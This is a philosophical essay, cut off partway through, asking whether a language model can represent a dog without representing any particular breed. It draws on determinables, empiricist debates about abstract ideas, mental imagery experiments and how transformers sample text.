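# Can a language model represent "a dog" without representing any particular kind of dog?

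## What does it mean to represent a dog but no particular kind of dog?

Philosophers call a general property a determinable, and the more specific ways of having it its determinates. For example, being red is a determinate of being coloured. This distinction helps us ask a precise question about language models, the programs that write the replies in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a user types "A dog is asleep in the hall" and mentions no breed, colour or size. When the model reads this sentence, does it represent a dog and leave the breed open, or does it always represent something more specific, such as one breed, several breeds with different weights, or a typical dog that stands in for the rest?

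A representation is anything that presents things as being some way, such as a sentence, a map, a drawing, a belief, or perhaps a pattern of numbers inside a computer. The way it presents things as being is its content. That content is general when it includes a determinable and leaves the determinates open. The sentence about the hall has general content because it would be true if either a beagle or a poodle were asleep there. Nobody disputes this, but it is harder to tell whether anything inside a reader of the sentence, human or machine, also has general content.

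### Colour, red and scarlet

The terms come from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, who wanted to explain in *Logic, Part I* (1921) how the similar-looking sentences "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man" differ. Plato belongs with other men because the adjective "human" is true of each of them. Johnson denied that red, green and blue are grouped this way, because he could find no further quality they share that makes them colours. He thought they are grouped by the special way they differ from each other. Red and blue exclude each other from the same place, whereas red and circular are merely different.

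Later philosophers have argued over that explanation, and some hold that red and blue do share the determinable, but they argue much less about how the relation behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, by Jessica Wilson, lists more than a dozen features of the relation, and scarlet illustrates the main ones. Scarlet is a specific way of being red, and red is a specific way of being coloured, so red is a determinable relative to scarlet and a determinate relative to colour. A scarlet thing must be red, but a red thing can be another shade. Determinates at the same level exclude each other, so no surface can be red all over and blue all over at once. A coloured thing must also have a specific colour at every level of detail, so it must be red, blue or some other colour, and also some exact shade of that colour.

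Johnson also insisted that a determinable has positive content and is more than a lack of detail. "Coloured" and "shaped" are both unspecific, but about different things, because each covers its own range. He said that a determinable generates its determinates. Anyone who understands "less than 4" has the notion of 3, 2 and 1, while someone can understand "the apostles of Jesus" without knowing that Peter was one of them. This suggests that a representation of a dog with a place for a colour but no value in it could differ from a representation in which colour does not figure at all.

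A representation can leave a property open and still settle some questions about it. Johnson's best example is a collection with more than seven members. It must also have more than five, but its number may or may not be divisible by four, since it could be twelve, like the apostles, or nine, like the muses. Once someone says that the collection has exactly twelve members, every question about its number has an answer. General content about a dog should likewise settle some questions, such as whether it is a mammal, and leave others unanswered, such as whether it is brown.

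### Genus, species and breed

Logicians had long had another way of getting from the general to the specific, which was to define a species as a genus plus a further feature, called the differentia. For example, a human is an animal that is also rational, and a square is a polygon with four equal sides and equal angles. Red can't be defined this way, because the only thing one could add to "coloured" to get "red" is redness itself, which already includes being coloured.

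"Beagle" seems at first to belong on the genus-and-species side of this divide. Claire Diederich (2024) explains in *The beauty of the beast*, a review of dog breeding, that a dog belongs to a breed if it meets the criteria in a written breed standard. Most of these criteria concern its build, and some concern its behaviour. A male Belgian Shepherd, for example, should stand 62 centimetres at the withers. According to *The challenges of pedigree dog health*, breed registries also require that both of a dog's parents already be in the breed's register. So a registered beagle seems to be a dog with a list of extra features, whereas red is not colour with extra features added.

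The line between determination and the genus-species relation is less sharp than textbooks make it. Johnson counted "circular" as a determinate of shape, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* points out that a circle can be defined by added features. Another common way to separate the two relations is to say that determination holds between properties, while genus and species hold between things such as animals and plants. Olivier Massin rejects this in *Determinables and Brute Similarities* (2013), arguing that either relation could in principle hold among properties or among things, so any difference between them must lie elsewhere.

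Johnson's own method for bringing natural kinds under his scheme suits dogs well. He wrote a broad kind as a row of capital letters, PQRST, each standing for an open determinable. For plants, P was the number of seed leaves, Q the position of the stamens, and so on. Replacing a capital with a small letter, which stands for a determinate, gives a narrower kind. This adds no new feature, because the open place was already there. On this treatment, "dog" is a row of open places for coat colour, height, ear shape, ancestry and much else, and "beagle" fills or narrows several of them, but not all. The standard for the Belgian Shepherd allows males to be up to 2 centimetres below the desirable height or 4 above it, so a male's breed does not settle his exact height.

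Breed still fails to meet two of the marks, one of which is exclusion. *A canine identity crisis* reports DNA results for 919 dogs from two American shelters, of which 45 were purebred. Twelve more had two purebred parents of different breeds. Roughly four in five of the 919 had at least two identifiable breeds in their recent ancestry, along with a portion that the test could not identify. Breeds combine in a dog's ancestry much as sweet and sour do in lemonade, which is a standard counterexample to exclusion even among sensory qualities.

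Breed also fails the requirement that a thing with a determinable must have some determinate of it. A dog must have some height, but it can have no breed. *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* classed 76% of about 2.2 million dogs as purebred or as a "designer" breed, meaning a deliberate cross, which leaves about a quarter with neither label. Diederich reports an estimate that pedigree dogs, a stricter category, make up only about 15% of European dogs.

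The question has to be asked separately for each property of the dog, because the answers could differ. A model might represent the dog in the hall as brown without representing it as any particular breed. Height fits Johnson's scheme exactly. Colour does too, if we ask about one patch of coat at a time, since a spaniel can be brown in one place and white in another. Breed fits if "mixed or none" counts as an answer, because every dog then has exactly one. That is a convention for classifying dogs more than a discovery about them, but it is enough for posing the question.

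### From dogs to representations of dogs

Johnson ended his chapter with a postulate he took to be universal, that things themselves are absolutely determinate even where people can describe them only roughly. Some philosophers doubt that this holds for everything. If it holds for dogs, each real dog has an exact height and an exact shade on every patch of its coat. One could use this to argue against general content.

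1. The model represents a dog.
2. Every dog has some specific colour.
3. So the model represents a dog that has some specific colour.
4. So there is some specific colour that the model represents the dog as having.

This argument fails because line 2 is a requirement on dogs, and a representation of a dog is not a dog. If the argument worked, nobody could represent a dog without giving it a particular colour, and we could answer the report's question without examining a model.

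Elizabeth Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, observes that one can think of a man without having any particular height in mind, but one cannot hit a man of no particular height, because no such man exists. Thinking of a man requires only a description, which can leave out his height. Similarly, she notes, someone who puts a book down on a table intends to put it on the table without having an exact spot in mind, although the book does land on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinables records a similar exception to the rule that every determinable needs a determinate, since a speckled hen that somebody merely imagines need not have a definite number of spots.

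The mistake in the argument lies between lines 3 and 4, and it is a mistake about scope, that is, about which part of a sentence governs which. With R for "the model represents that", and breed in place of colour, the two claims are:

- R (there is a breed b, and there is a dog of breed b)
- There is a breed b such that R (there is a dog of breed b)

In the upper claim, "there is a breed" is part of what the model represents, and no particular breed is singled out. In the lower claim, those words fall outside what the model represents, so there is a specific breed, such as the beagle, that the model represents the dog as belonging to. The upper claim does not imply the lower, just as a person can be sure that some raffle ticket will win without being sure of any particular ticket that it will win.

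Line 3 need not hold either. A representation might present a dog without representing anything about its colour, not even that it has one. Here, that also counts as leaving the colour open. Line 4 rules out general content about colour, and nothing weaker does.

Philosophers of language study this difference in verbs like "want", "seek" and "draw". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* retells W. V. Quine's example of a man who wants a sloop. He may want a certain boat in the harbour, or he may want relief from not having a sloop, without wanting any particular one. In another of its examples, saying that the painter Guercino drew a dog might mean that he drew somebody's actual dog, or that he made up a dog and drew no particular one.

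Guercino's case also shows how easy it is to confuse representing no particular dog with representing no particular kind of dog. A drawing of an invented dog depicts no particular dog, yet it can show short hair, heavy shoulders and a docked tail in full detail. A model could likewise represent no particular dog but still represent a particular kind. If a user describes her own dog Bella, the text is about an individual dog. If she asks for a story about a beagle, she specifies a breed but no individual, and if she asks for a story about a dog, she specifies neither.

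This removes one argument that nothing could have general content, but it doesn't show that any mind or machine does. Some media do require specific details. A colour photograph that shows a dog's coat in daylight, for example, has to show the coat's colour. Whether thought is more like photographs or sentences in this respect is an old dispute about general ideas, and it needs a separate discussion.

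### Vagueness, ambiguity, ignorance and generic statements

Several other phenomena look like general content, and a test that confused them with it would measure the wrong thing.

An expression is vague if it has borderline cases. "A big dog" is vague because a dog of 25 kilograms may be neither clearly big nor clearly not big. "A dog of more than 30 kilograms" has a sharp boundary but still leaves open the dog's exact weight, colour and breed. Johnson's "greater than 7" is likewise completely precise but still general.

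An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and a reader has to settle on one to understand the sentence. "Boxer", for example, can mean a dog or an athlete. "Dog" does not mean beagle in one sense and poodle in another. The sentence "Ann has a dog and so does Ben" shows this, because it sounds normal even if hers is a beagle and his is a poodle. By contrast, "Ann trains a boxer and so does Ben" sounds like a joke if hers is an athlete and his is a dog. A reader who has not yet decided which kind of boxer is meant is considering two possible meanings, each of which may be quite specific.

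Not knowing a dog's breed is different from leaving it undecided. A postman who hears barking behind a gate does not know the dog's breed, but the dog has one (or is a mongrel), and he could look over the gate to find out. A novelist who has written only "somewhere a dog barked" has no breed to look up, and she can leave it undecided for the whole book. The postman's thought may well have general content too, so ignorance and general content often occur together, but ignorance requires a fact that someone is missing. When a model replies that it does not know the breed of a dog it invented, the reply describes an undecided breed as unknown, unless the model's state already represents a breed that the reply leaves out.

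Finally, generic statements are about dogs in general. "A dog needs exercise every day" isn't about one individual dog, and it remains true despite occasional exceptions, such as a dog with a broken leg. "A dog is asleep in the hall" has the same grammatical subject but is true only if there is a dog in the hall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intensional verbs warns against confusing generic and unspecific readings. "Lois admires an extraterrestrial" can mean that extraterrestrials are among the kinds of thing she admires, which is different from saying that she admires one unspecified alien. Producing true sentences about dogs as a species therefore doesn't establish that a model can represent one dog without specifying its breed.

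### How a language model computes and samples text

So far, the question applies to any reader. How language models compute makes them differ from human readers in a few ways, and these differences narrow the possible answers.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word such as "dog" is usually one token, while a rare one such as "Affenpinscher" is likely to be several. The context is the whole sequence of tokens available to the model at a given moment, including any instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's messages and everything the model has written so far.

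Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, and a further calculation then changes each list separately. The resulting numbers are the model's activations, and the activations for the text so far make up the model state. The constants in these calculations are the weights, which are set during training and do not change in ordinary use.

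The model uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. A separate step, sampling, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context. The model runs again on the longer context, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

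A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the pick is. If token i has score $z_i$ and the temperature is T, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented example, only three words can follow "The dog is a", each of them a single token: "labrador" with a score of 2, "beagle" with 1 and "poodle" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "labrador" rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to about 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampling procedure picks "labrador" practically every time. The scores and the state that produced them are the same in all these cases, because temperature is applied only after the scores are computed.

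The three percentages are probabilities of words, not the model's opinion about the dog. After "The dog is", a real model would spread its probability over "asleep", "a", "barking" and thousands of other tokens, most of which do not name a breed. Rival descriptions of a model's state differ on whether a spread over breed names means that the state represents several possible dogs, or one general dog along with a tendency to produce certain breed names.

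The only random step in this process is picking a token. Everything before that is arithmetic on the weights and the tokens in the context. The weights do not change during a conversation, so if two conversations contain the same tokens in the same order, the model computes the same activations in both, however those tokens were produced. Implementations store intermediate results between steps to save time, but the model would get the same numbers by recomputing them. The only new information that one step passes to the next is the chosen token, which is now part of the text.

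Suppose two users each type "Think of a dog and don't tell me the breed", and the model replies "Done" to both. Because the text is identical, the model's state is the same in both conversations, so it cannot have settled on a beagle for one user and a poodle for the other (a run-specific choice). Either it has not settled on a breed at all, or the text has settled the same breed in both conversations (a prompt-fixed choice).

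Hidden reasoning is an important exception. Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, and the service may hide it from the user. This reasoning consists of sampled tokens like any others, so it might contain the word "beagle" in one conversation and "poodle" in the other. If the service keeps the reasoning in the context for the next turn, the model receives different input in each conversation and its states can differ, even though the conversations look identical to the users. If the service discards the reasoning after each reply, the states at the next turn are again the same. Anyone who uses the principle has to know which the service does.

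Two runs on the same text can also differ slightly because computers round off numbers and a busy server may add them in a different order each time. Occasionally this is enough to change the output when the choice is very close. A provider may also replace the model or alter its hidden instructions from one day to the next. These differences call for care in experiments, but they don't give the model a place to store a hidden choice of breed.

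Every activation is an exact number, but that doesn't make the content specific. The ink in a printed "dog" also has an exact outline and shade of black, but the word doesn't specify a breed.

Because the same text yields the same state, an experimenter can copy a conversation with a model at a chosen point and continue each copy, or fork, separately, which nobody can do with a person. She can ask for the dog's colour in one fork and its breed in another, then repeat the breed question in a hundred more and count the answers. All the forks start from the same state, so no answer can influence another, whereas a person who has just said "a beagle" will go on imagining a beagle. In a transformer whose attention runs only to earlier positions, adding the question does not change the activations for the text before it. But the question adds new positions with new activations, and the answer comes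 from those. So when a fork produces "a beagle", the breed may have been in the state all along, or the model may have arrived at it only after the question was added.

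## Can any mind represent a kind without representing an instance of it?

John Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume set out the main positions on this question, as it applies to people, between 1689 and 1739. All three were empiricists, who hold that the mind gets its materials from experience, and they called these materials "ideas". We only ever experience particular triangles and particular dogs, so an empiricist has to explain how people can think about triangles or dogs in general.

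### The triangle that is all and none

Locke thought that people make general ideas by abstraction from their ideas of particular things, rather than being born with them. In Mattey's example from *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the word "horse" is the sign of a general idea, and an animal is a horse if it conforms to that idea.

Berkeley gives the fullest description of how minds are supposed to do this, though he opposes the view. In *A treatise concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he describes a mind that forms the idea of a man by keeping only what Peter, James and John have in common. The idea includes colour, because every man has some colour, but it can't include white, black or any other particular colour, because men do not all share one. It also includes height, but not tall, short or middling height. In Johnson's vocabulary, the idea keeps determinables, such as colour,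 and drops determinates, such as white.

The theory became notorious through a passage in Book IV of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke argues there that children start with ideas of particular things and reach general ones slowly, because general ideas take effort. His example is the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once".

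"All" and "none" suggest different things. If the idea is none of these triangles, it leaves out side lengths and angle sizes, much as a definition does. If it is all of them, it must both include and exclude a right angle. Locke adds that the idea combines parts of several inconsistent ideas, which sounds more like "all", although parts of inconsistent ideas need not conflict. *Locke's Triangles* (1988) argues that critics have wrongly treated the passage as an aberration or a rhetorical flourish, and that Locke is noticing what his views about simple ideas imply for abstraction. Similarly, someone who reads "a dog" could have no breed in mind or several at once.

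### Particular ideas put to general use

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* lists three charges Berkeley made against abstract ideas: nobody can form them, nobody needs them, and they are inconsistent. The inconsistency charge works only if Locke meant "all". The charge that nobody can form them would count against Locke on either reading, so it matters most here.

Berkeley starts from what he finds when he looks into his own mind. He can imagine a man with two heads, or a man's upper body joined to a horse, and he can imagine a hand apart from its body. But "whatever hand or eye I imagine, it must have some particular shape and colour". He treats imagining a thing and representing it to himself as the same activity. With a dog in place of the hand, his reasoning seems to be:

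1. An idea represents a thing by resembling it.
2. A dog has a colour, a size and a shape, so an idea that resembles a dog has them too.
3. Nothing can have a colour without having some particular colour, and the same goes for size and shape.
4. So every idea of a dog has a particular colour, size and shape.

Locke could accept line 3, which says that a thing with a determinable property, such as colour, must have some determinate form of it, such as brown. But line 1 fails if representations need not resemble what they represent. The word "dog" represents dogs without having fur or legs. If an idea represents a dog in the same way, it needs no coat colour of its own, so line 3 does not require it to have a particular one. Even if line 1 is true, line 2 is doubtful, because one thing can resemble another in only some respects, as a pencil outline resembles a dog in shape but not in colour.

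Another of Berkeley's arguments does not depend on resemblance. He says he can separate in thought only things that could exist separately. A hand could exist without its body, but nothing could be coloured without being some particular colour. However, "separate" is ambiguous here. Someone can think of a dog without giving it a colour and without conceiving of a colourless dog, and Berkeley comes close to granting this. He admits that a man may consider a figure "merely as triangular" and pay no attention to its particular angles or sides, but he denies that the man has an idea in which they are missing.

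Berkeley held that we can prove things about all triangles because a particular idea becomes general when someone uses it to stand for others of its kind. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half may draw a black line an inch long, and it stands for every line. A geometer may also picture a right-angled isosceles triangle while proving that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. The proof covers every other triangle because it doesn't rely on that triangle's right angle or equal sides. In the usual version, the geometer draws a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side, and shows that the triangle's three angles fit side by side along it, which works for a triangle of any shape. The proof of Pythagoras's theorem does use the right angle, so it covers only right-angled triangles.

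On Berkeley's account, the thinker pictures a fully specific dog, and the thought is general because the reasoning doesn't use the features particular to that dog. This makes it hard to tell Berkeley's thinker from Locke's by their conclusions. Someone who pictures a beagle, but concludes nothing that depends on its being a beagle, will say the same things about dogs as someone who pictures no breed, unless asked which dog they have in mind.

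Berkeley's remarks about words weaken his case against Locke. He notes that the definition of a triangle, a flat surface bounded by three straight lines, doesn't specify its size, its colour or the lengths of its sides. He concludes that no single settled idea corresponds to the word. But a person who understands the definition has understood something that leaves these details open, whatever images come to mind. Berkeley also allows that people mostly use names as they use letters in algebra, where a letter marks a particular quantity but need not bring it to mind at every step. So he accepts that people reason with general signs, and denies only that they also have abstract ideas. A language model takes in and produces words, so his account of words applies to it better than his account of images.

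### An image and a habit

In *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume calls this theory one of the greatest recent discoveries in learning and sets out to put it beyond doubt. He thinks that the idea of a man always has one precise size, and that the mind can still cover the other sizes well enough for ordinary purposes. This is his answer to a dilemma. The idea stands for men of every size, so it seems that it must represent either every possible size at once or no particular size. Philosophers had chosen the second option because they thought the first would require a mind with infinite capacity.

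Hume gives three arguments that every idea must be precise. One is that people can separate in thought only what is really different, and the exact length of a line is not different from the line. This has the same weakness as the argument about separation that he inherited from Berkeley. A builder who thinks "I need a plank" can leave its length out of his thought without separating the plank from its length.

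Another argument is that ideas must have a definite degree of every quality because they are fainter copies of what appears to the senses, which always has definite degrees. But copies can lose information. A black-and-white photocopy of a colour photograph of a spaniel doesn't show whether its coat is brown or dark red. The senses probably don't always deliver such precise content either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes someone looking at a landscape who shifts attention from a tree to a mountain range. As the attention moves, the person sees the mountains in more specific detail and the tree in less.

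Hume's remaining argument is that a triangle with no precise proportions could not exist, and that what is absurd in reality is also absurd as an idea. He supports this by claiming that forming an idea of an object is the same as simply forming an idea, because the idea's reference to an object is external to it. He treats a requirement on triangles as a requirement on representations of triangles, which is the same mistake as in the argument about the dog in the hall.

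Hume argued that ideas must be precise, but he also explained how a precise idea can represent a whole kind. In his account, when we notice that several things resemble each other, we apply one name to all of them. Later, the name brings to mind one of these things in full detail, along with a habit of recalling others when needed. The others are present only "in power". Suppose someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and then claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. This is true of the triangle they pictured, but scalene and isosceles triangles at once "crowd in upon us", and we realize the claim is false in general.

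One image can even serve for several words. Hume says that an equilateral triangle an inch high may come to mind when someone talks about figures, regular figures, triangles or equilateral triangles. The image is the same each time, but the thoughts differ because the person is ready to bring up a different range of other examples. The answer to Hume's question therefore depends on whether the representation is only the image, which is of one triangle, or also includes the habit of bringing up other examples, which makes it cover triangles in general.

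Why, then, is the image needed at all? Hume admits that when people mention a large number, such as a thousand, they usually have no adequate idea of it, only a power to produce one using the decimal system. He could have said the same of "dog", but he insists that people always form the idea of some individual when they use a general term. He also says that nobody can think about the shape of a white marble globe without thinking about its colour, and that a person who seems to do so is really comparing it with a black globe. That is a claim about what happens in people's minds, and psychologists have since found ways to investigate it.

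### Hens, tigers and stick figures

Twentieth-century philosophers returned to the subject with the puzzle of the speckled hen. You glance at a speckled hen and see that it has speckles, but you can't say how many. Suppose that seeing the hen means having a picture of it in your mind. If the picture has a definite number of speckles, you can't tell what that number is from your own experience. If it doesn't, the picture has speckles but no particular number of them, which Hume would have called a contradiction. The puzzle is usually associated with Roderick Chisholm, who wrote a short paper on it in 1942, although Ullman, in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, traces it to a book that A. J. Ayer published two years earlier.

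Daniel Dennett's example is a person who imagines a striped tiger without imagining any particular number of stripes. This makes the puzzle clearer than the hen does, because one could count a real hen's speckles, but there is no real tiger whose stripes one could count. A painting of a striped tiger has to show some number of stripes, whereas a description can just include the word "striped". Dennett concluded that imagining is more like describing than like having a picture.

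Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, who believed that mental images are like pictures, replied that people can be just as unsure about the stripes of a real tiger in front of them. This reply works well for stripes, because few people can count them at a glance, but less well for properties that people can hardly miss, such as the colour of a ball in plain view.

In his 1983 paper *The Photographic Fallacy in the Debate about Mental Imagery*, Ned Block objected to an assumption behind the tiger argument. The fallacy is to expect every picture to be as specific as a photograph. A stick figure is a picture of a person, but it doesn't show whether the person is wearing clothes. Someone who sketches a tiger can suggest its stripes with quick hatching, and the number of pencil marks need not represent the number of stripes. So an image that leaves the number of stripes open might still be a picture.

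Block was defending mental pictures, but his point also helps Locke. Berkeley and Hume both inferred that because an idea is a picture, it must be specific in every respect. A stick figure is a counterexample, so a general idea could even be a picture, if it is sketchy.

### What pictures and sentences have to settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the content of a representation from its format. A picture and a sentence can have the same content, such as a red apple on a green table, but represent it in different ways. Many parts of the picture represent parts of the scene, so half of the picture may show half the apple. Few parts of the sentence do this; "is a red", for example, represents no part of the scene.

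The format of a representation determines which details it can leave out. A sentence or a line drawing can omit the colour that a colour photograph of a dog has to show. But the drawing usually has to show whether the dog is curled up or stretched out, because the artist has to draw the legs in some position. Sentences force some choices too. An English speaker who mentions dogs normally has to choose between "a dog" and "dogs", whereas a Mandarin speaker can use the same noun for one dog or several.

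This is why the old dispute became one about format. In what the encyclopedia calls the Imagery Debate of the 1980s, Kosslyn argued that mental images represent as pictures do, and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they represent as sentences do. Pylyshyn's side took the details missing from mental images as evidence that they represent as sentences do. Given Block's objection, the missing details are evidence of little more than that mental images don't represent as photographs do, since a line drawing can leave out colour too.

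The debate also gives a reason to distrust introspection, the method Berkeley recommended to his readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a survey of philosophers and psychologists found that those with vivid imagery were more likely to think of images as pictures, and those with weaker imagery as sentences. Some people report no conscious imagery, a condition called aphantasia, yet can still talk about dogs. This is evidence against the view that every use of a general word brings up an image, but it isn't decisive, because some people with aphantasia seem to have imagery they aren't aware of.

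### The ball and the table

Until recently, philosophers and psychologists argued about missing details largely from examples. Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023) collected data from more than 1,800 people in the five studies of *Non-commitment in mental imagery*. They asked participants to imagine, as vividly as they could, a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then listed nine properties and asked whether each had been part of the image. Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches* names six of these: the colour and size of the ball, the shape and size of the table, and the person's height and hair colour. Anyone watching the scene would find most of these hard to miss, so Kosslyn's reply about the tiger doesn't account for images that lack them.

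In the first study, 78 percent of participants said at least two of the nine properties had not been part of their image. Ullman reports that most people left out between two and four. The researchers call this non-commitment, meaning that the person never decided on the property when making the image. A second study found non-commitment in other scenes, such as a shopper putting a piece of fruit in a bag.

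People left out some properties more often than others. Nearly everyone pictured the size of the fruit and, in a scene with an animal, where the person was relative to the animal, but about 80 percent said their image did not include the person's clothes. What people leave out may also depend on the scene. Discover's *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details* reports that a strong majority pictured the person's gender in the ball scene, whereas Ullman, whose examples come mostly from the other scenes, lists gender among the properties that very few people included.

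Some people who answered "no" might have pictured a red ball and forgotten its colour, or had only a hazy impression of it. To check this, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the experiment with the added answers "I don't know", "I don't remember" and "Other". If "no" had been a substitute for these, many people should have switched to them, but they made up only about 4 percent of responses, and the pattern of "yes" and "no" stayed much the same. Two further studies found non-commitment even among people with generally vivid imaginations and people who said they had imagined this scene very vividly. Scientific American quotes Ullman on participants who called their image "super vivid, like real life" and then said they hadn't bothered with the ball's colour.

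In the final study, the researchers dropped the option of saying that a property wasn't part of the image and asked people to describe each property in their own words. Participants could still write that they hadn't thought about it, but for every property, nearly 100 percent gave a detailed answer. Even for clothes, which most people in the other studies had left out, 99 percent reported something. One participant described a fitted black shirt, jeans ripped at the cuffs, and white Converse shoes with a red streak at the edge of the sole.

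These people may have pictured the shoes all along. Ullman can't rule this out, but he thinks it more likely that people make sparse images and fill in the details when asked, without noticing. The neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra told Discover that people probably do see these details in the mind's eye by the time they describe them, even if they didn't at first. If so, they are truthfully describing an image that the question helped to produce.

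Abou-Alwan, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Analysis of Imagination Content*, asked 23 undergraduates to describe what they imagined in response to prompts such as "office" and "food court", and found colour in 96 percent of the imaginings. Being asked for a description may have led the students to add colours, so this result may not conflict with the ball experiments.

The method's obvious weakness is that it relies on what people say about their own images. The psychologist and philosopher Jorge Morales suggested to Scientific American that researchers could ask people to visualise a lamp, ask whether it was on or off, and measure their pupils, since pupils respond to imagined brightness. The extra answer options help identify people who know they have forgotten something, but someone who pictured a red ball and kept no memory of its colour could still sincerely answer "no".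 People often miss details of real scenes, and they might also miss details of their own images.

A follow-up preprint, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, tested this possibility as part of three experiments with 3,895 people. The researchers briefly showed some participants real images and recorded which properties they failed to notice. If people who imagine a scene picture everything and then overlook parts of it, they should tend to overlook the same properties. The researchers found no correlation between the properties people missed in real images and those they left out of imagined ones, as Ullman had predicted. This result counts against the most natural version of the objection, but it doesn't exclude every kind of forgetting, because memory for imagined scenes could fail in different ways.

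The preprint also reports the order in which people build a scene. They first placed the main people and objects in relation to each other, then added physical properties, and finally added surface details such as colour and texture. The order stayed the same when the researchers interrupted or constrained the process. In Kosslyn's similar theory, people generate a skeleton of overall shape and add other details as needed. Ullman compares the process to a video game, where a programmer can create a ball, give it a size and a path, and leave its colour unspecified until the game has to draw it. He presents this as a proposal that goes beyond the data.

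If he is right, people have a format that Berkeley and Hume did not consider. It places objects in space, as a picture does, but it can omit colour, as a sentence can. Hume's habit would still be there, since people can supply a colour whenever someone asks for one, but the fully detailed individual that Hume thought every general word must bring to mind would be missing. Answers to the yes-or-no question don't distinguish people who imagined a ball of some colour or other from people who imagined nothing about its colour, but Berkeley said that he could do neither.

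### Abstraction in neural networks

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that convolutional neural networks, which researchers use mainly to recognise what is in an image, could help with the empiricists' problem. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), his view is that these networks can help us understand how brains learn abstractions from examples and produce examples from abstractions. Locke had said that the mind leaves out what is peculiar to each triangle, but he had no mechanism for it. Buckner's mechanism, as quoted in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019), is a series of layers that repeatedly transform the input into a simpler form. They keep the features that matter for the task "while controlling for nuisance variation", meaning variation that makes no difference to the right answer.

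Max pooling, a common operation, shows how a network can leave something out. Suppose a filter looks for a vertical edge at four neighbouring places in an image and gives the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. Max pooling keeps only the highest score, 0.9. The result would have been the same if the 0.9 had come from any of the other three places, so it indicates that there is an edge somewhere in the region but not where. If it represents anything, it represents a determinable, position within the region, without a determinate, and it does so in the "none" sense of Locke's phrase, because it doesn't contain four edges at once.

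Berkeley could object that 0.9 is not an idea and doesn't resemble an edge. That objection relies on his first premise, which a defender of Buckner can reject. A more serious question is whether trained networks abstract from the properties a person would ignore. If a network has abstracted from colour, changing only the colours in an image should not change its answer.

*Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) reports a test of this kind. The researchers trained a convolutional network to recognise the number of objects in an image, using numbers small enough for a person to tell at a glance. When they swapped the colours of the objects and the background but kept the geometry the same, the network's average accuracy was only 0.42. It also failed badly when they replaced the objects with ring-shaped outlines. A child who can see that there are three white dots on black can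 also see three black dots on white, but this network had not learned number apart from colour. In that respect, its representation of "three" was closer to a particular idea than to an abstract one, and it lacked the readiness that, on Hume's account, makes a particular idea general.

The network could do well on its training images without ignoring the colours, so its failure does not show that such networks can't abstract. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports experiments in which convolutional networks dealt correctly with new items that shared no features with their training data. The networks in both papers are old by now. Together, the papers suggest that abstraction depends on a network's design and on what its training rewards, so Buckner's claim is best read as being about what such networks can do.

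A network could pass the colour test without settling the whole dispute. It might answer "dog" for both a brown dog and a white one while its earlier layers still encoded the difference in colour. If a layer's activations are exactly the same for both dogs, the colour cannot be recovered from that layer alone. If they differ, the layer may still encode the colour even though the network does not use it in its answer, just as Berkeley's geometer does not use the right angle. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Buckner takes no position on whether individual units store the abstractions or whether networks learn human concepts.

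Unlike an image-recognition network, which has to discard the colour of the dog in a picture to reach a general representation, a language model that reads "A dog is asleep in the hall" receives no colour to discard. We still need to find out whether the model adds one, and whether it does so before anyone asks about the colour.

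## What could a model's state be before it has named a breed?

Suppose a model has read the request "Write a story about a dog" but has not yet written a word. The story may later call the dog a labrador, or it may never mention a breed. There are at least five ways to describe what the model's state now contains about the breed: a fixed instance, general content, a weighted set, a default instance, or no content about dogs at all.

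### Five descriptions of one state

If the state contains a fixed instance, it already represents one breed, say labrador. What the model later writes about the dog's coat, weight and habits follows from that breed, though perhaps imperfectly, just as a novelist who has pictured a labrador may still write "spaniel" because it sounds better. The prompt alone must determine the breed, so it is the same in every conversation that opens with this request. This description is false if no single breed in the state accounts for how the later details fit together. It resembles Berkeley's and Hume's claim that every idea of a dog is of some fully specific dog, but it doesn't include their explanation of how that idea can stand for other dogs.

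If the state has general content, it represents "dog" and what goes with it, such as being a mammal, but leaves the breed open. The model settles on a breed only if the text requires one. This account is false if the state already represents the dog as one breed or as a weighted range of breeds, or if it doesn't represent a dog at all. The account matches the "none" reading of Locke's triangle. In *Perceiving Indeterminately*, the philosopher Bence Nanay argues that people can represent things this way. Someone who has heard only that a dress is red can represent it as red without representing it as any particular shade.

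The state could be a weighted set, which represents several breeds at once, each with its own weight. This is closer to the "all" reading of Locke's triangle, except that the weights keep the incompatible breeds apart as alternatives. This account is false if the state doesn't represent the breeds separately, so that nothing in it connects labradors with smooth coats and poodles with curly ones.

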